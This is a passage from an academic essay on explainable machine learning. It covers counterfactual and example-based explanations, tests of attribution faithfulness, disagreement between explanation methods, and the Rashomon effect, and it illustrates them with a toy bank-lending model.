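Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, accept that race is socially constructed but maintain that it can be a cause. They compare it to redness in the case of a bird that pecks at anything red. The pecking depends on redness, even though nobody can make an object red without making it crimson, scarlet or some other shade. Similarly, changing race always means changing some of the features that make it up. The analyst has to state which features those are, and others can then challenge the list.

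Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024), in *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, keep a person's race fixed and ask what other circumstances would have changed that person's outcome. They then compare the opportunities open to different people. For example, if an employer hires every majority applicant but only qualified minority applicants, the comparison shows that only minority applicants have to be qualified to get the job.

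If the model has race as an input, an examiner can change the entry and run the model again. The result is a fact about the model, whatever the correct account of race, and Huang and Grote would let Nora use it to demand a review. Kasirzadeh and Smart's objection is stronger against claims about how Nora would have fared had her race been different, because her income and address might have been different too. The objection also matters for the lending model, which has no entry for race. In a segregated city, someone would have to decide whether postcode is part of what race is there, which running the model can't settle.

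### Neighbours, prototypes and influential cases

Example-based explanations usually show similar inputs that had the same or a similar result (Haag, 2024). Methods differ in how they choose these inputs. In *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance*, Haag pooled user experiments and found no significant difference in users' task performance between example-based explanations, counterfactuals and attributions.

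A nearest-neighbour explanation measures the distance from the applicant to every case in the records and shows the closest few. The officer might see five similar applicants, all of whom the bank refused. The explanation is easy to compute and uses real cases, but those cases may have played no part in the decision. If the distance used only the applicants' recorded features, the method would show the same five people for a completely different model.

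Prototypes are a small set of cases chosen to represent all the others. One standard method chooses m records p₁, …, pₘ to minimise

Σᵢ minⱼ d(xᵢ, pⱼ)

This is the sum of the distances from each record to its closest prototype. Suppose again that nearly all the bank's applicants have both features or neither. With m = 2, the prototypes are an approved applicant with both and a refused applicant with neither. They summarise the records well, but the officer cannot learn from them how the model treats applicants with only one of the features. She would see the same two prototypes if the model approved everyone with a steady income.

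Influence estimates measure how a model's output would change if one case had been missing from the training data. Suppose each score in the lending model is the repayment rate among past applicants who match on both features. Ten had a steady income but no prosperous postcode, and three of them repaid, so the score for that group is 0.3. Removing one of the three who repaid would lower the score to 2/9, or about 0.22, while removing one of the seven who defaulted would raise it to 3/9, or about 0.33. Removing an applicant who had both a steady income and a prosperous postcode would not change it.

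In a neural network, all cases help to set the same weights, so any of them could matter. Retraining the network without each case in turn would take far too long. Influence functions instead estimate the change in the output for x after removing training case z:

change ≈ (1/n) × ∇f(x) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here n is the number of training cases, and ∇L(z) shows how the error on z responds to each weight. H describes how sharply the average training error curves as the weights change. H⁻¹∇L(z)/n is the estimated shift in the weights, and ∇f(x) converts it into a shift in the output. The estimate assumes that training ended at a well-defined minimum and that the shift is small. Large networks often don't reach such a minimum, so the listed cases may not be the ones that retraining would identify. Even an exact result would show which cases mattered, but not what about them mattered.

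### Alike to a person and alike to the model

Kasirzadeh and Smart point out that examples and prototypes need a notion of similarity, just as counterfactuals do. For a table of data, similarity may be a scaled distance between features. For images, distances between pixels work badly because moving a photograph slightly to one side changes nearly every pixel, so developers often compare the numbers that a late layer of the network computes from each image. These numbers are closer to what the model uses, but people can't read them, and two photographs may be close because of a shared background that nobody notices.

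In the lending model, different measures of closeness can give different results. The applicant with only a steady income differs by one feature from an applicant with neither feature and from an applicant with both, but his score is 0.2 away from the first applicant's and 0.6 away from the second's. An officer would see a great difference between an applicant who always paid his bills and one who never did, but they are identical to the model if their incomes and postcodes match, because it receives no repayment history.

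With image models, by contrast, a change too slight for people to notice can make the network label a photograph as something else entirely, as Wachter and colleagues note. Researchers call this change an adversarial perturbation and find it by much the same search as a counterfactual. The altered image is a true counterfactual, but a person who compares it with the original sees no difference and learns nothing about why the label changed.

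### What a true counterfactual guarantees

Anyone with access to the model can check a counterfactual by running the altered input once and seeing whether the decision changes. It is harder to check that no input closer to the original would also change the decision. The search can settle on an input that is only the best among those near it, so Wachter and colleagues start the search from several random points and keep the best result. Some other methods can guarantee closeness, but only by the chosen distance measure.

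Shapley attributions summarise several runs of the model, and the 0.45 that the applicant with both features gets for income does not correspond to any single run. The counterfactual "without a steady income, he would have scored 0.2" describes an actual run, but it doesn't show what he would have scored if he had lost the postcode instead.

Wachter and colleagues argue that counterfactuals have the advantage of not trying to convey the model's logic, which the applicant doesn't need to understand. But the officer needs to understand it to say what the model would do with other people. The counterfactual for the applicant who scored 0.3 gives the officer two rows of the table and, like any local explanation, fits more than one global rule.

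A counterfactual can reveal more if someone has proved that it makes the fewest possible changes. For the applicant with neither feature, such a proof would show that neither single change alters the decision, so the officer would know all four decisions. But she would learn every decision only because the table is so small. With 20 yes/no features and a counterfactual that changes two of them, she would know the decisions for 22 of the 1,048,576 possible applicants: the original applicant, the 20 who differ from him in one feature, and the one in the counterfactual.

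## Tests of whether an explanation matches the model

People can check a counterfactual by running the model once, but they can't check an attribution such as "income 0.45, postcode 0.35" that way. The natural way to check an attribution is to compare it with a record of the model's reasons. The toy lending model's four-row table is such a record, but a trained network has none that people can read.

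Looking at an explanation reveals little about whether it matches the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a picture without using a trained model. Some of the maps looked strikingly like the tracings.

Comparing a map with an expert's markings doesn't by itself show whether the map matches the model. Suppose the map for an X-ray model highlights a hospital's watermark, while a radiologist has circled a tumour. The map may be wrong, or the model may really use the watermark. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, point out that agreement with outside annotations confirms an explanation only if we assume that the model already tracks what was annotated.

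Researchers therefore change the model or its input, and check whether the explanation fits what happens.

### Randomising the weights

Adebayo and colleagues reasoned that destroying what a network has learned should change a map of that learning. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the map for the same image at each step.

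The plain gradient passed this test, and so did Grad-CAM, which uses a late layer to mark coarse regions. Guided backpropagation failed because its pictures hardly changed even when every weight was random. It is a variant of the gradient that gives cleaner pictures by setting negative values to zero on the way back through the network. Integrated gradients had a mixed result. The outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers were randomized, but the correlation between the signed values before and after randomization fell to zero almost at once. The method multiplies each slope by the difference between the photograph and the baseline, so shapes in the photograph stay visible regardless of what the network has learned.

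In a second experiment, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels. The networks memorised the wrong labels and did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten zero. An analyst who looked only at the map could have taken it for a sensible explanation.

Later work found that the test can reject good methods and accept bad ones. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a good method can fail because of the task it is tested on. For example, a handwritten digit on a black background is the only thing in the picture, so the maps for a trained network and a random one may both mark the digit. That similarity comes from the task and is not evidence against the method.

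*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) showed that a useless method can pass a randomisation test. A method that outputs random noise produces a different map each time, so it gets close to the best possible score. The paper also explained why a faithful map should keep some of its structure. If the lower layers of a network don't respond to the surface of a lake, no weights above them can make the output depend on it, so the lake should stay dark in the map before and after the upper layers are randomised. In one network with connections that carry signals past a layer, randomising that layer left the class scores clearly correlated with the original ones, so the model had changed less than the test assumes.

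Passing the test therefore rules out very little. The test is still in use, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), a paper on a newer kind of image model, takes the low similarity after randomisation to suggest that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees", although random noise would also have produced low similarity.

### Removing the features ranked highest

Another family of tests changes the input. If an explanation ranks the important features first, removing them should change the output a lot. For the lending applicant with both features, the actual drops in score can be set beside the drops that two attributions predict:

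| Removed | Actual drop | Shapley values predict | Gradient predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.7 |
| Postcode | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.6 |
| Both | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.3 |

A measure called infidelity averages the squared errors of such predictions:

infidelity = average of [φ · I − (f(x) − f(x − I))]²

Here φ is the list of attributions and I is the change to the input. If the test removes one feature at a time, the gradient has an infidelity of zero and the Shapley values do not. If it also removes both features together and weights the three cases equally, the Shapley values do better, with an infidelity of 0.04 against the gradient's 0.08. If the test only removed everything at once, the Shapley values would have an infidelity of zero. Sarpong and Commey note that methods whose attributions add up to the change in output from the baseline pass that test trivially.

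Two common measures for text apply to a selected set of words instead. Comprehensiveness is how much deleting those words lowers the model's score, and sufficiency is how much deleting all the other words lowers it. A good selection should have high comprehensiveness and a low sufficiency score, but the two measures can disagree about which selection is better. Suppose a different lending model starts at 0.1, adds 0.6 for a steady income, large savings or both, and adds 0.2 for a prosperous postcode. An applicant with all three features scores 0.9. Keeping only income gives 0.7 and keeping only the postcode gives 0.3, so income is the better explanation by sufficiency. Deleting income changes nothing, because the savings remain, while deleting the postcode lowers the score by 0.2, so the postcode is better by comprehensiveness.

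Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that any two of the criteria infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They don't regard this as measurement error because, in their view, "faithful" leaves open what an explanation claims about the model, which comparisons are relevant to that claim and how to combine the results. They say an evaluator has to give reasons for each of these choices.

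The evaluator also has to choose a replacement for each removed feature. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that the ranking of attribution methods in removal tests depends heavily on this choice. The altered inputs are also often unrealistic, so the output may fall merely because the training data contained nothing like them.

Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain") in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). They removed the features that an explanation method ranked highest from the data, trained a new model on what was left, and measured its accuracy. They repeated the training five times for each explanation method and level of removal. A large loss of accuracy means that the removed features carried information that the rest did not.

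Some popular methods did poorly on ROAR. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), which proposed a rival method, ran the test on a set of small photographs. With integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and a version of SHAP for deep networks, accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels had been removed. Guided backpropagation had done much better in the test by Binder and colleagues, who covered parts of the image with blurred patches and did not retrain the model. It clearly beat the plain gradient in that test, although it had done worse than the plain gradient under weight randomisation.

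Because ROAR retrains the model, it can also miss features that the deployed model relies on. Suppose again that nearly all the bank's applicants have both features or neither. If the bank deletes the postcode column and retrains, the new model can use income and do almost as well. ROAR would rate the postcode as unimportant, although removing it from one application lowers the deployed model's score from 0.9 to 0.3. *GANMEX* (2020) argues more generally that ROAR measures a series of new models, so its results reflect which features matter in the dataset more than which ones matter to the original model.

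Even as a measure of the data, ROAR has known faults. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) shows that the shape of the removed area can reveal the class, for instance when a method always blanks out the side of the picture where the object stood, and a retrained network can learn from that shape. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), in its version for a 2026 workshop, reports a persistent bias in favour of blurry maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation* had already reported that smoothing its own maps improved their ROAR result.

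### Planting a rule

A researcher who designs the task can know in advance which parts of an image a correct saliency map should highlight. Yona and Greenfeld joined photographs in pairs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and always took the label from the image in one fixed group of classes, which in this example is the espresso. A network can do well only by using that image. They also added shapes to pictures of digits and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape.

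Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation marked the right object. In the photograph task, an untrained network's maps marked both halves of the pair. So guided backpropagation, which had failed the test by Adebayo and colleagues, did reflect the model when the task made that possible. The evidence is mainly example maps, and the network for the photographs was right only about 77% of the time, so it may not have followed the planted rule in every case.

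Tests like this need fewer assumptions than the others, but they only cover models built to be easy to check. A method that finds the espresso may still fail on a credit network with hundreds of overlapping features. Knowing a model's rule also doesn't always determine the right numbers. The lending model's table contains its whole rule, but we can't tell from it whether income should get 0.45 or 0.7.

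### What practitioners do when methods disagree

A data scientist at a bank usually has no planted rule to check an explanation against and often has no time for retraining, but she can run several explanation methods and see whether they agree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, 22 of whom almost always did this. Twenty-one had often found that the methods disagreed. They minded when the methods named different top features, or gave them a different order or sign, but not when only the numbers differed, since LIME and SHAP use different scales.

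Krishna and colleagues devised measures based on these complaints. One of them, feature agreement, is the share of top k features that two methods have in common. Stricter measures require the shared features to have the same rank, the same sign, or both. They then compared six methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP, the gradient and integrated gradients, on four datasets.

Feature agreement was fairly high on records of criminal defendants, but this means little because the records had only seven features and the comparison used the top five, so any two lists had to share at least three. On news articles, the comparison used the top 11 words, and most pairs of methods gave the same word the same rank less than 10% of the time. Disagreement was also stronger on loan applications, which had 20 features, than on the defendants' records. For images, agreement depended on the size of the parts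 being ranked. LIME and Kernel SHAP shared about 95% of their top regions, while the pixel rankings from integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, were almost uncorrelated.

Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations for the same prediction and asked which they would rely on when the two disagreed. Participants chose Kernel SHAP in 67% of the disagreements that included it, and the gradient multiplied by the input in 7%. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or publication date. Another third were that one explanation matched intuition better, which is a judgment of plausibility. Of the 14 participants who had encountered disagreements in their own work, seven had personal rules of thumb, five had no way to decide, and only two proposed measuring faithfulness.

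Disagreement doesn't prove that any of the methods is unfaithful. Two correct attributions can differ because they measure different things, as when they use different baselines. Agreement doesn't prove that the methods are faithful either, because they can all obscure the same thing, such as the combined effect of income and postcode. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them. Practitioners would then not have to choose between conflicting explanations, but they would still have to find out whether the shared explanation was the one they needed.

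### An impossibility theorem

People often use an attribution to infer what the model would do if a feature changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024) proved that for a large class of methods this inference can be no better than guessing.

The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the change in output from the baseline. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function.

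There are also two assumptions about the setting. First, the baseline must include values outside the range around the applicant that the question covers. Second, for any behavior inside that range, the class of possible models must include models that share that behavior but follow different straight-line pieces outside the range. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption.

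Suppose a loan officer wants to know whether a raise would help an applicant who earns £40,000. The baseline is a salary of £20,000, and two models give these scores:

| Salary | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| £20,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| £30,000 | 0.35 | 0.8 |
| £40,000 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| £50,000 | 0.85 | 0.4 |

With only one feature, completeness alone determines the attribution, which is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 for both models. Yet a raise helps the applicant under model A, while a raise to £50,000 would lose him the loan under model B.

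The proof generalises this trick. For any behaviour near the applicant, rising or falling, and any number chosen as the attribution, it is possible to build a model that depends on salary alone, has that behaviour near £40,000, and bends elsewhere until the baseline score gives the chosen number. Linearity ensures that the other features don't affect the result. A rising model and a falling model can therefore always have the same attribution. Whatever rule the officer uses to read the attribution, she will say "rising" with the same probability p for both. She is right about the rising model with probability p and about the falling model with probability 1 − p. These probabilities add up to 1, as they would if she had tossed a coin.

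This is a worst-case result, and a bank's training might never produce a model like B. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, one of them about credit approval. They used each explanation method to predict whether the score would go up or down with a feature, and whether it was sensitive to the feature at all. They then checked the predictions by varying the feature by up to 10% of its range in each direction and running the model. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, probably because the questions were about small changes. On images every method was close to guessing, but each feature was a single pixel, and few people read a saliency map one pixel at a time.

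Salary accounts for a difference of 0.5 from the baseline in both models, so the attribution is correct despite the theorem. But it does not follow that a higher salary would help. That inference is valid if the model is linear. For a small enough change in salary, the gradient correctly shows whether an increase would help.

### Asking the model

The officer could simply enter a salary of £50,000 and run the model. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this approach: state the question exactly, then run the model on enough altered inputs to answer it. They also worked out how many runs it takes to discover whether a model is sensitive to a feature, if its output can't change faster than some known rate L. With n random changes of size up to δ, the chance of detecting an effect of at least ε is

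1 − (1 − 2ε / Lδ)ⁿ

and the test never reports an effect that isn't there. Take L = 1, a 5% change in the feature and an effect of 1% on the output. Five runs then detect the effect with a probability of 92%. For ten features that vary together, such as ten pixels of a watermark, it takes about 20,000 runs. The number grows exponentially with the features, so this works for a definite question about a few of them, but not for "what is the model doing?"

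Some evaluations from 2026 take the same direct approach to language models. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) artificially changed 116 features inside a language model and compared the effects with the attributions. SHAP and integrated gradients ranked how much each feature mattered with some success, with correlations of 0.26 to 0.28. Their correlation with the direction of the effect was near zero in the simpler of the two set-ups and not statistically significant in either. The weights of a plain linear classifier predicted direction better, with a correlation of 0.41.

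*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) changes how the model is trained instead of changing the explanation method. It calls an attribution faithful only if it predicts the effects of specified changes to the input, and if the model's training included inputs changed in that way. Masking a word is a fair test of such a model because its training included masked words. Gradients fail this standard because they describe changes much smaller than the ones people care about. Methods that delete features fail because the model wasn't trained on inputs with those features deleted. A bank would have to adopt the standard before training its model, so it can't use the standard to justify explanations of a model already in use.

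None of this shows that newer post-hoc methods are more faithful in general, and anyone claiming that they are would have to name the test. Shanklin and colleagues examine such a choice for American lenders, who must tell refused applicants the "principal reasons" for the decision. One US bank has proposed selecting those reasons with a form of Shapley value. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the legal setting supports some of the choices in the bank's procedure and leaves others open.

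## Equally accurate models with different explanations

An explanation can pass every test of faithfulness and still describe only the model that the bank trained. Another model might predict repayment just as well in a different way. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* points out that training a neural network a second time could produce an equally good model that works quite differently inside.

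### A second lending model

The table sets a new model, the postcode model, beside the original one.

| Steady income | Prosperous postcode | Original model | Postcode model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Yes | No | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| No | Yes | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The postcode model ignores income. Suppose that in the bank's records the two features always occur together. Half the applicants have both, and 90% of them repaid. The other half have neither, and 10% of them repaid. Each applicant in the records then gets the same score from both models, so the models are equally accurate on those records by any measure.

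Their explanations differ, though. When an applicant with both features is compared with one who has neither, income has a Shapley value of 0.45 and postcode 0.35 in the original model, but 0 and 0.8 in the postcode model. To get a loan, a refused applicant with neither feature would need both under the original model, but only a different postcode under the postcode model.

The records do not constrain the scores in the two middle rows. Let a be the score for income alone and b the score for postcode alone, each of which can be anything from 0 to 1. The Shapley value is then 0.4 + (a − b)/2 for income and 0.4 − (a − b)/2 for postcode. The value for income can therefore be anything from −0.1 to 0.9, and a negative value means that a steady income counts against the applicant. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* cites a 2022 paper by Brunet and colleagues in which real models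 with nearly identical accuracy gave attributions of opposite sign to the same feature, and no diagnostic predicted when this would happen.

### The Rashomon set

The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crime. He had noticed that most finite datasets have no single best model, only many good descriptions. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, proposed studying all the good models together, as a Rashomon set. Their standard of comparison was a reference model chosen in advance, such as a flowchart that an emergency room already uses. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, compared each model with the best one on the training data instead:

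R(ε) = { f ∈ F : L(f) ≤ L(f̂) + ε }

F is the class of models under consideration, such as all decision trees up to a certain depth. L(f) is the average error of model f on the data, and f̂ is the model in F with the smallest error. ε is how much worse than f̂ a model can be and still count as good.

With squared error, both lending models have an L of 0.09, so both are in the set even when ε is 0. A few unusual applicants make little difference. Suppose that 1% of applicants have only one of the two features, split evenly between the two, and that they repay at the rates the original model predicts, 30% and 20%. The original model's error is then 0.091 and the postcode model's is 0.094, so the postcode model stays in the set if ε is 0.003 or more.

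### Different predictions, different explanations

Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025), in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, reviewed 80 papers on this subject and distinguished two effects. Good models can give the same person different predictions (predictive multiplicity), or they can have different explanations even if all their predictions match (explanation multiplicity). On the bank's records, the lending models show only explanation multiplicity. But for an applicant with a prosperous postcode and no steady income, one model outputs 0.2 and the other 0.9.

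Advice based on a counterfactual can therefore go out of date. Ganesh and colleagues report that counterfactuals from one good model often fail on another. Suppose the bank uses the postcode model and tells an applicant with neither feature that he would have got the loan with a prosperous postcode. He moves to one, but meanwhile the bank retrains and ends up with the original model, which scores him 0.2. He still can't get the loan, although what the bank told him was true at the time.

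### How far good models disagree

Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon in the Streets*, measured explanation multiplicity on 2,131 real driving scenes. The models had to identify what the car was doing, such as steering left slowly, from the positions and movements of the objects around it. The researchers trained 100 sets of boosted decision trees, all performing within 2% of each other. They also trained 116 graph neural networks, which process a scene as a web of related objects, and kept the 32 that came within 5% of the best.

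For each scene, they took the object that a model treated as the cause of the car's action and used SHAP to rank more than 40 features of that object and its relation to the car. They compared the models' rankings with Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings.

| Models | All predictions | Predictions with the right object |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.32 | 0.40 |
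| Graph neural networks | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The right-hand column is the fairer test of explanation multiplicity, because in the other column the models may be ranking the features of different objects. Kendall's W gives the order of unimportant features as much weight as the order of important ones. The models agreed more about which features belonged at the top, so someone who sees only the top few reasons would notice less disagreement than these figures suggest. Even so, 0.14 is very low for networks that had all picked out the right object. Spieker and colleagues couldn't tell whether the differing reasons were mistakes, since a car may have more than one good reason to stop, such as a person on a crossing and a ball rolling into the road.

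Some of the variation comes from chance during training. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained networks in pools of 100 on three tabular datasets and two image datasets. The networks in a pool differed only in their random starting weights, only in the order of their training data, only in their dropout (which switches off random units during training), or in all three. A network counted as good if its test accuracy was within a chosen margin, from 0.1 to 3 percentage points, of the best in its pool.

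Predictive multiplicity was measured as the share of test cases on which at least two good networks disagreed. For one collection of small colour photographs, this share reached about 50%, although average accuracy was around 86% and hardly varied. For pictures of clothing, it was usually below 20%. A case counts even if only one network differs from the rest, so any given pair of networks would disagree much less often.

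Apicella and colleagues measured explanation multiplicity separately, comparing only pairs of networks that had put the same input in the same class. For each pair, they calculated the share of top-ranked features that the two networks had in common, under four attribution methods. On tabular data, changing the starting weights generally gave the lowest overlap and more disagreement in predictions, although it often left the fewest good networks. Changing the data order or the dropout gave more good networks, and these agreed more. The differences were smaller on images. A bank therefore can't use the number of good models it has found to judge how much its explanations might vary. Apicella and colleagues also warn that low overlap doesn't prove that two networks work differently inside.

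### A range of importance

Fisher and colleagues' response to the Rashomon effect was to report how important a feature could be to any good model. They first defined the reliance of a single model on a feature:

MR(f) = (error of f with the feature scrambled) / (error of f with the true values)

An analyst scrambles income by giving each applicant the income of another applicant chosen at random. A result of 1 means that the model does not rely on income, and 2 means that scrambling income doubles its error. The original lending model has a reliance of 2.5 on income and 2.0 on postcode, while the postcode model has a reliance of 1 on income and 4.6 on postcode.

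Model class reliance, a term from Fisher and colleagues, is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance on a feature in the whole Rashomon set. Among all lending models that give scores from 0 to 1 and fit the records perfectly, the range is 1 to 5.5 for both income and postcode. The minimum of 1 means that a good model can work without income or without postcode. The separate ranges don't show that every good model must use at least one of the two features.

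Fisher and colleagues note that ranges become wide when features are correlated, and they offer a variant that scrambles a feature only among people who match on the others. In the lending records, applicants with the same postcode always have the same income, so this scrambling changes nothing and every model's reliance on income is 1. This result correctly shows that income adds no information beyond the postcode but, like conditional filling, it doesn't show which feature a particular model uses.

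Outsiders can also use a range to learn about a model they can't open. Fisher and colleagues studied COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting rearrest, by looking at a broad class of models that predicted its scores fairly well. From the range in how much those models relied on race, sex and their possible proxies, they concluded that these features were probably not the dominant factors in COMPAS's scores. This conclusion assumes that at least one of those models relied on the features as much as COMPAS did.

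### Statements that hold for every good model

If the lowest reliance on a feature is above 1, every good model in the class relies on it. An analyst can look for other statements that hold for every good model. For example, all the lending models that fit the records would approve an applicant who acquired both features, so the bank could safely advise someone with neither to acquire both, even if it expected to retrain its model. That may be more than the applicant needs to do, because under the postcode model he only has to move.

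To prove that a statement holds for every good model, an analyst needs the whole set of good models or a mathematical bound on it. *Allocation Multiplicity* (Jain, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists the model classes for which programs can enumerate the set: decision trees, simple scoring systems, and additive models with few terms, which add up one curve per feature. Linear regression has infinitely many good models, but a formula describes them. According to *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026), their weights form an ellipsoid around the best-fitting weights. *VAR* (2025), which presents a tool for exploring these sets, reports that researchers have only incomplete samples for rule lists and neural networks.

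An analyst can use a sample of models to disprove a general claim about them, but not to prove it. If one accurate network ignores income, then accurate networks don't have to use it, but even if a hundred sampled networks all use income, another might not. Even a complete list of accurate decision trees doesn't cover the neural networks that the bank might have used.

Spieker and colleagues suggest looking for a "consensus explanation" consisting of the features that are most consistently important across good models. Apicella and colleagues advise anyone who combines attributions to report how often each feature ranks near the top. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025), which concerns models of gene activity, recommends first checking whether the explanations cluster around a single explanation. Suppose, for example, that half the good lending models use only income and half use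 only postcode. The average attribution is then 0.4 for each feature, which matches none of the models.

### Averaging and reconciling models

A bank can also combine the models themselves. *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (2023) found that combined models had more similar explanations than single models did. The average of the two lending models gives 0.2 for income alone and 0.55 for postcode alone, with Shapley values of 0.225 and 0.575 for the applicant with both. These values accurately describe the average, but they explain the bank's decisions only if the bank uses the average to make them. The original model refuses the applicant with only a prosperous postcode, whom the average would approve.

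Haghighat and colleagues took the 25 best models on each of four datasets, including COMPAS records, and corrected them where their predictions disagreed. They repeatedly picked the pairs whose predictions differed most and checked which model had predicted the actual outcomes worse for the people on whom the pair disagreed. They moved that model's predictions towards both the outcomes and the average of all 25 models, and kept the change only if it reduced the error. After this procedure, pairs of models differed by more than 0.05 between 90.5% and 99.8% less often, depending on the dataset. Accuracy changed by between −0.7% and +2.6% compared with averaging the models.

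Much predictive multiplicity therefore seems to be correctable error, at least on these datasets. But the procedure needs cases where the models disagree and the outcome is known. The original model and the postcode model agree about everyone in the bank's records, so the procedure would change neither model, and their explanations would still differ.

### The simple model in a large set

Semenova and colleagues used the Rashomon effect to argue that if many models are accurate, some of them may also be simple enough to read. They assume that every model in a complicated class has a model from a simpler class within a certain distance of it. If the Rashomon set is large enough to contain some complicated model and everything within that distance of it, then it also contains that model's simple neighbour, which is therefore nearly as accurate as the best complicated model.

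*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) gives a rule of thumb for judging the set's size without measuring it. If several very different learning methods perform about equally well on the data, the set is probably large. A bank could check this in an afternoon, before deciding that it needs an opaque model. Finding the simple model may still be hard, because the argument proves only that it exists, and the search for the best small model can take impractically long. The argument also fails where no simple class of models comes close to the complicated one, which may be true for photographs and X-rays.

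The postcode model is a simple model of this kind. Anyone can read its rule, and it fits the records as well as the original. But it doesn't explain the original model, so the bank would have to use it in place of the original. A model that uses only income would be just as simple and fit the records equally well. The evidence doesn't favor either simple model, but the bank can choose between them on other grounds, such as fairness.

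### What a true explanation leaves open

Suppose the original model refuses an applicant who has a prosperous postcode but no steady income. The explanation on the officer's screen is that he has no steady income. This is true of the model, which would have approved him if he had one. But it doesn't show that the evidence required the refusal, because the postcode model would have given him 0.9 and the records contain nobody like him. If the officer tells him that people in his position tend not to repay, she is claiming something the bank has never observed.

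Haghighat and colleagues cite Emily Black and colleagues, who call this problem a "crisis of justifiability" because someone refused by one model may reasonably object if an equally accurate one would have approved them. Jain and colleagues argue that using a single good model is not arbitrary. They follow Creel and Hellman, who call a model arbitrary only if it does not serve the decision-maker's purposes, and a good model does serve them. They accept that using one model may be unfair for other reasons, for instance if so many decision-makers use it that the same people lose out everywhere. Their argument rebuts the charge of arbitrariness, but the evidence about the applicant is still missing.

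Agreement among all the good models wouldn't settle the matter either. Jain and colleagues point out that biased data can make every one of them treat some qualified people as risky. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) gives a more general reason why accuracy can't show how the world works. Let o be everything that the bank records, and z something that it doesn't, such as whether an applicant's family would help with repayments. Any account q of how z relates to the records gives a joint distribution

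p(o, z) = p(o) × q(z | o)

and summing over z always gives back the same p(o). Incompatible accounts of z therefore fit the records equally well, and more records of the same kind can't decide between them. The choice between the two lending models is easier, because it concerns features that the bank does record. Lending to a few dozen people with only one of them would help to decide it.

An officer who oversees one deployed model can reply that it doesn't matter to her whether other models would have decided differently. To foresee that her model will refuse the next applicant without a steady income, she has to know how that model works. Spieker and colleagues propose that people stop asking why a model made a prediction and ask instead what reasons a good model could have had. That would serve the officer poorly, because the applicant wants to know about the model that refused him. In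 the Austrian case, the customer's right likewise concerned the assessment that Dun & Bradstreet had actually made.

The reply is sound as long as she only has to predict what this model will do and the bank doesn't replace it. After retraining, what she has learned may be false, even if the model's accuracy hasn't changed. And if she is also supposed to overturn wrong refusals, the other good models are useful to her. Apicella and colleagues recommend treating cases on which good models strongly disagree as uncertain, instead of showing a single prediction or explanation without qualification. The applicant who scores 0.2 on one model and 0.9 on another would be such a case, so she would have a reason to ask for his bank statements before refusing him.

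## What it takes to understand a model, and whether an approximation can supply it

A bank officer who has to predict what her model will do with the next applicant needs to understand it, but she will usually have to rely on a simplified explanation of it. Philosophers disagree about whether people can understand something through an account that is partly false. If people can't, better approximations won't help her, and the bank should follow Rudin's advice and use a model that people can read.

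### Understanding one refusal and understanding the model

The officer may know why the model refused one applicant without knowing how the model works. She may know, for example, that it refused the applicant who scored 0.3 because of his postcode. Philosophers call this explanatory understanding, and they call understanding a whole subject or system objectual understanding. An officer with objectual understanding of the model also knows how income and postcode together affect its decisions about everyone else.

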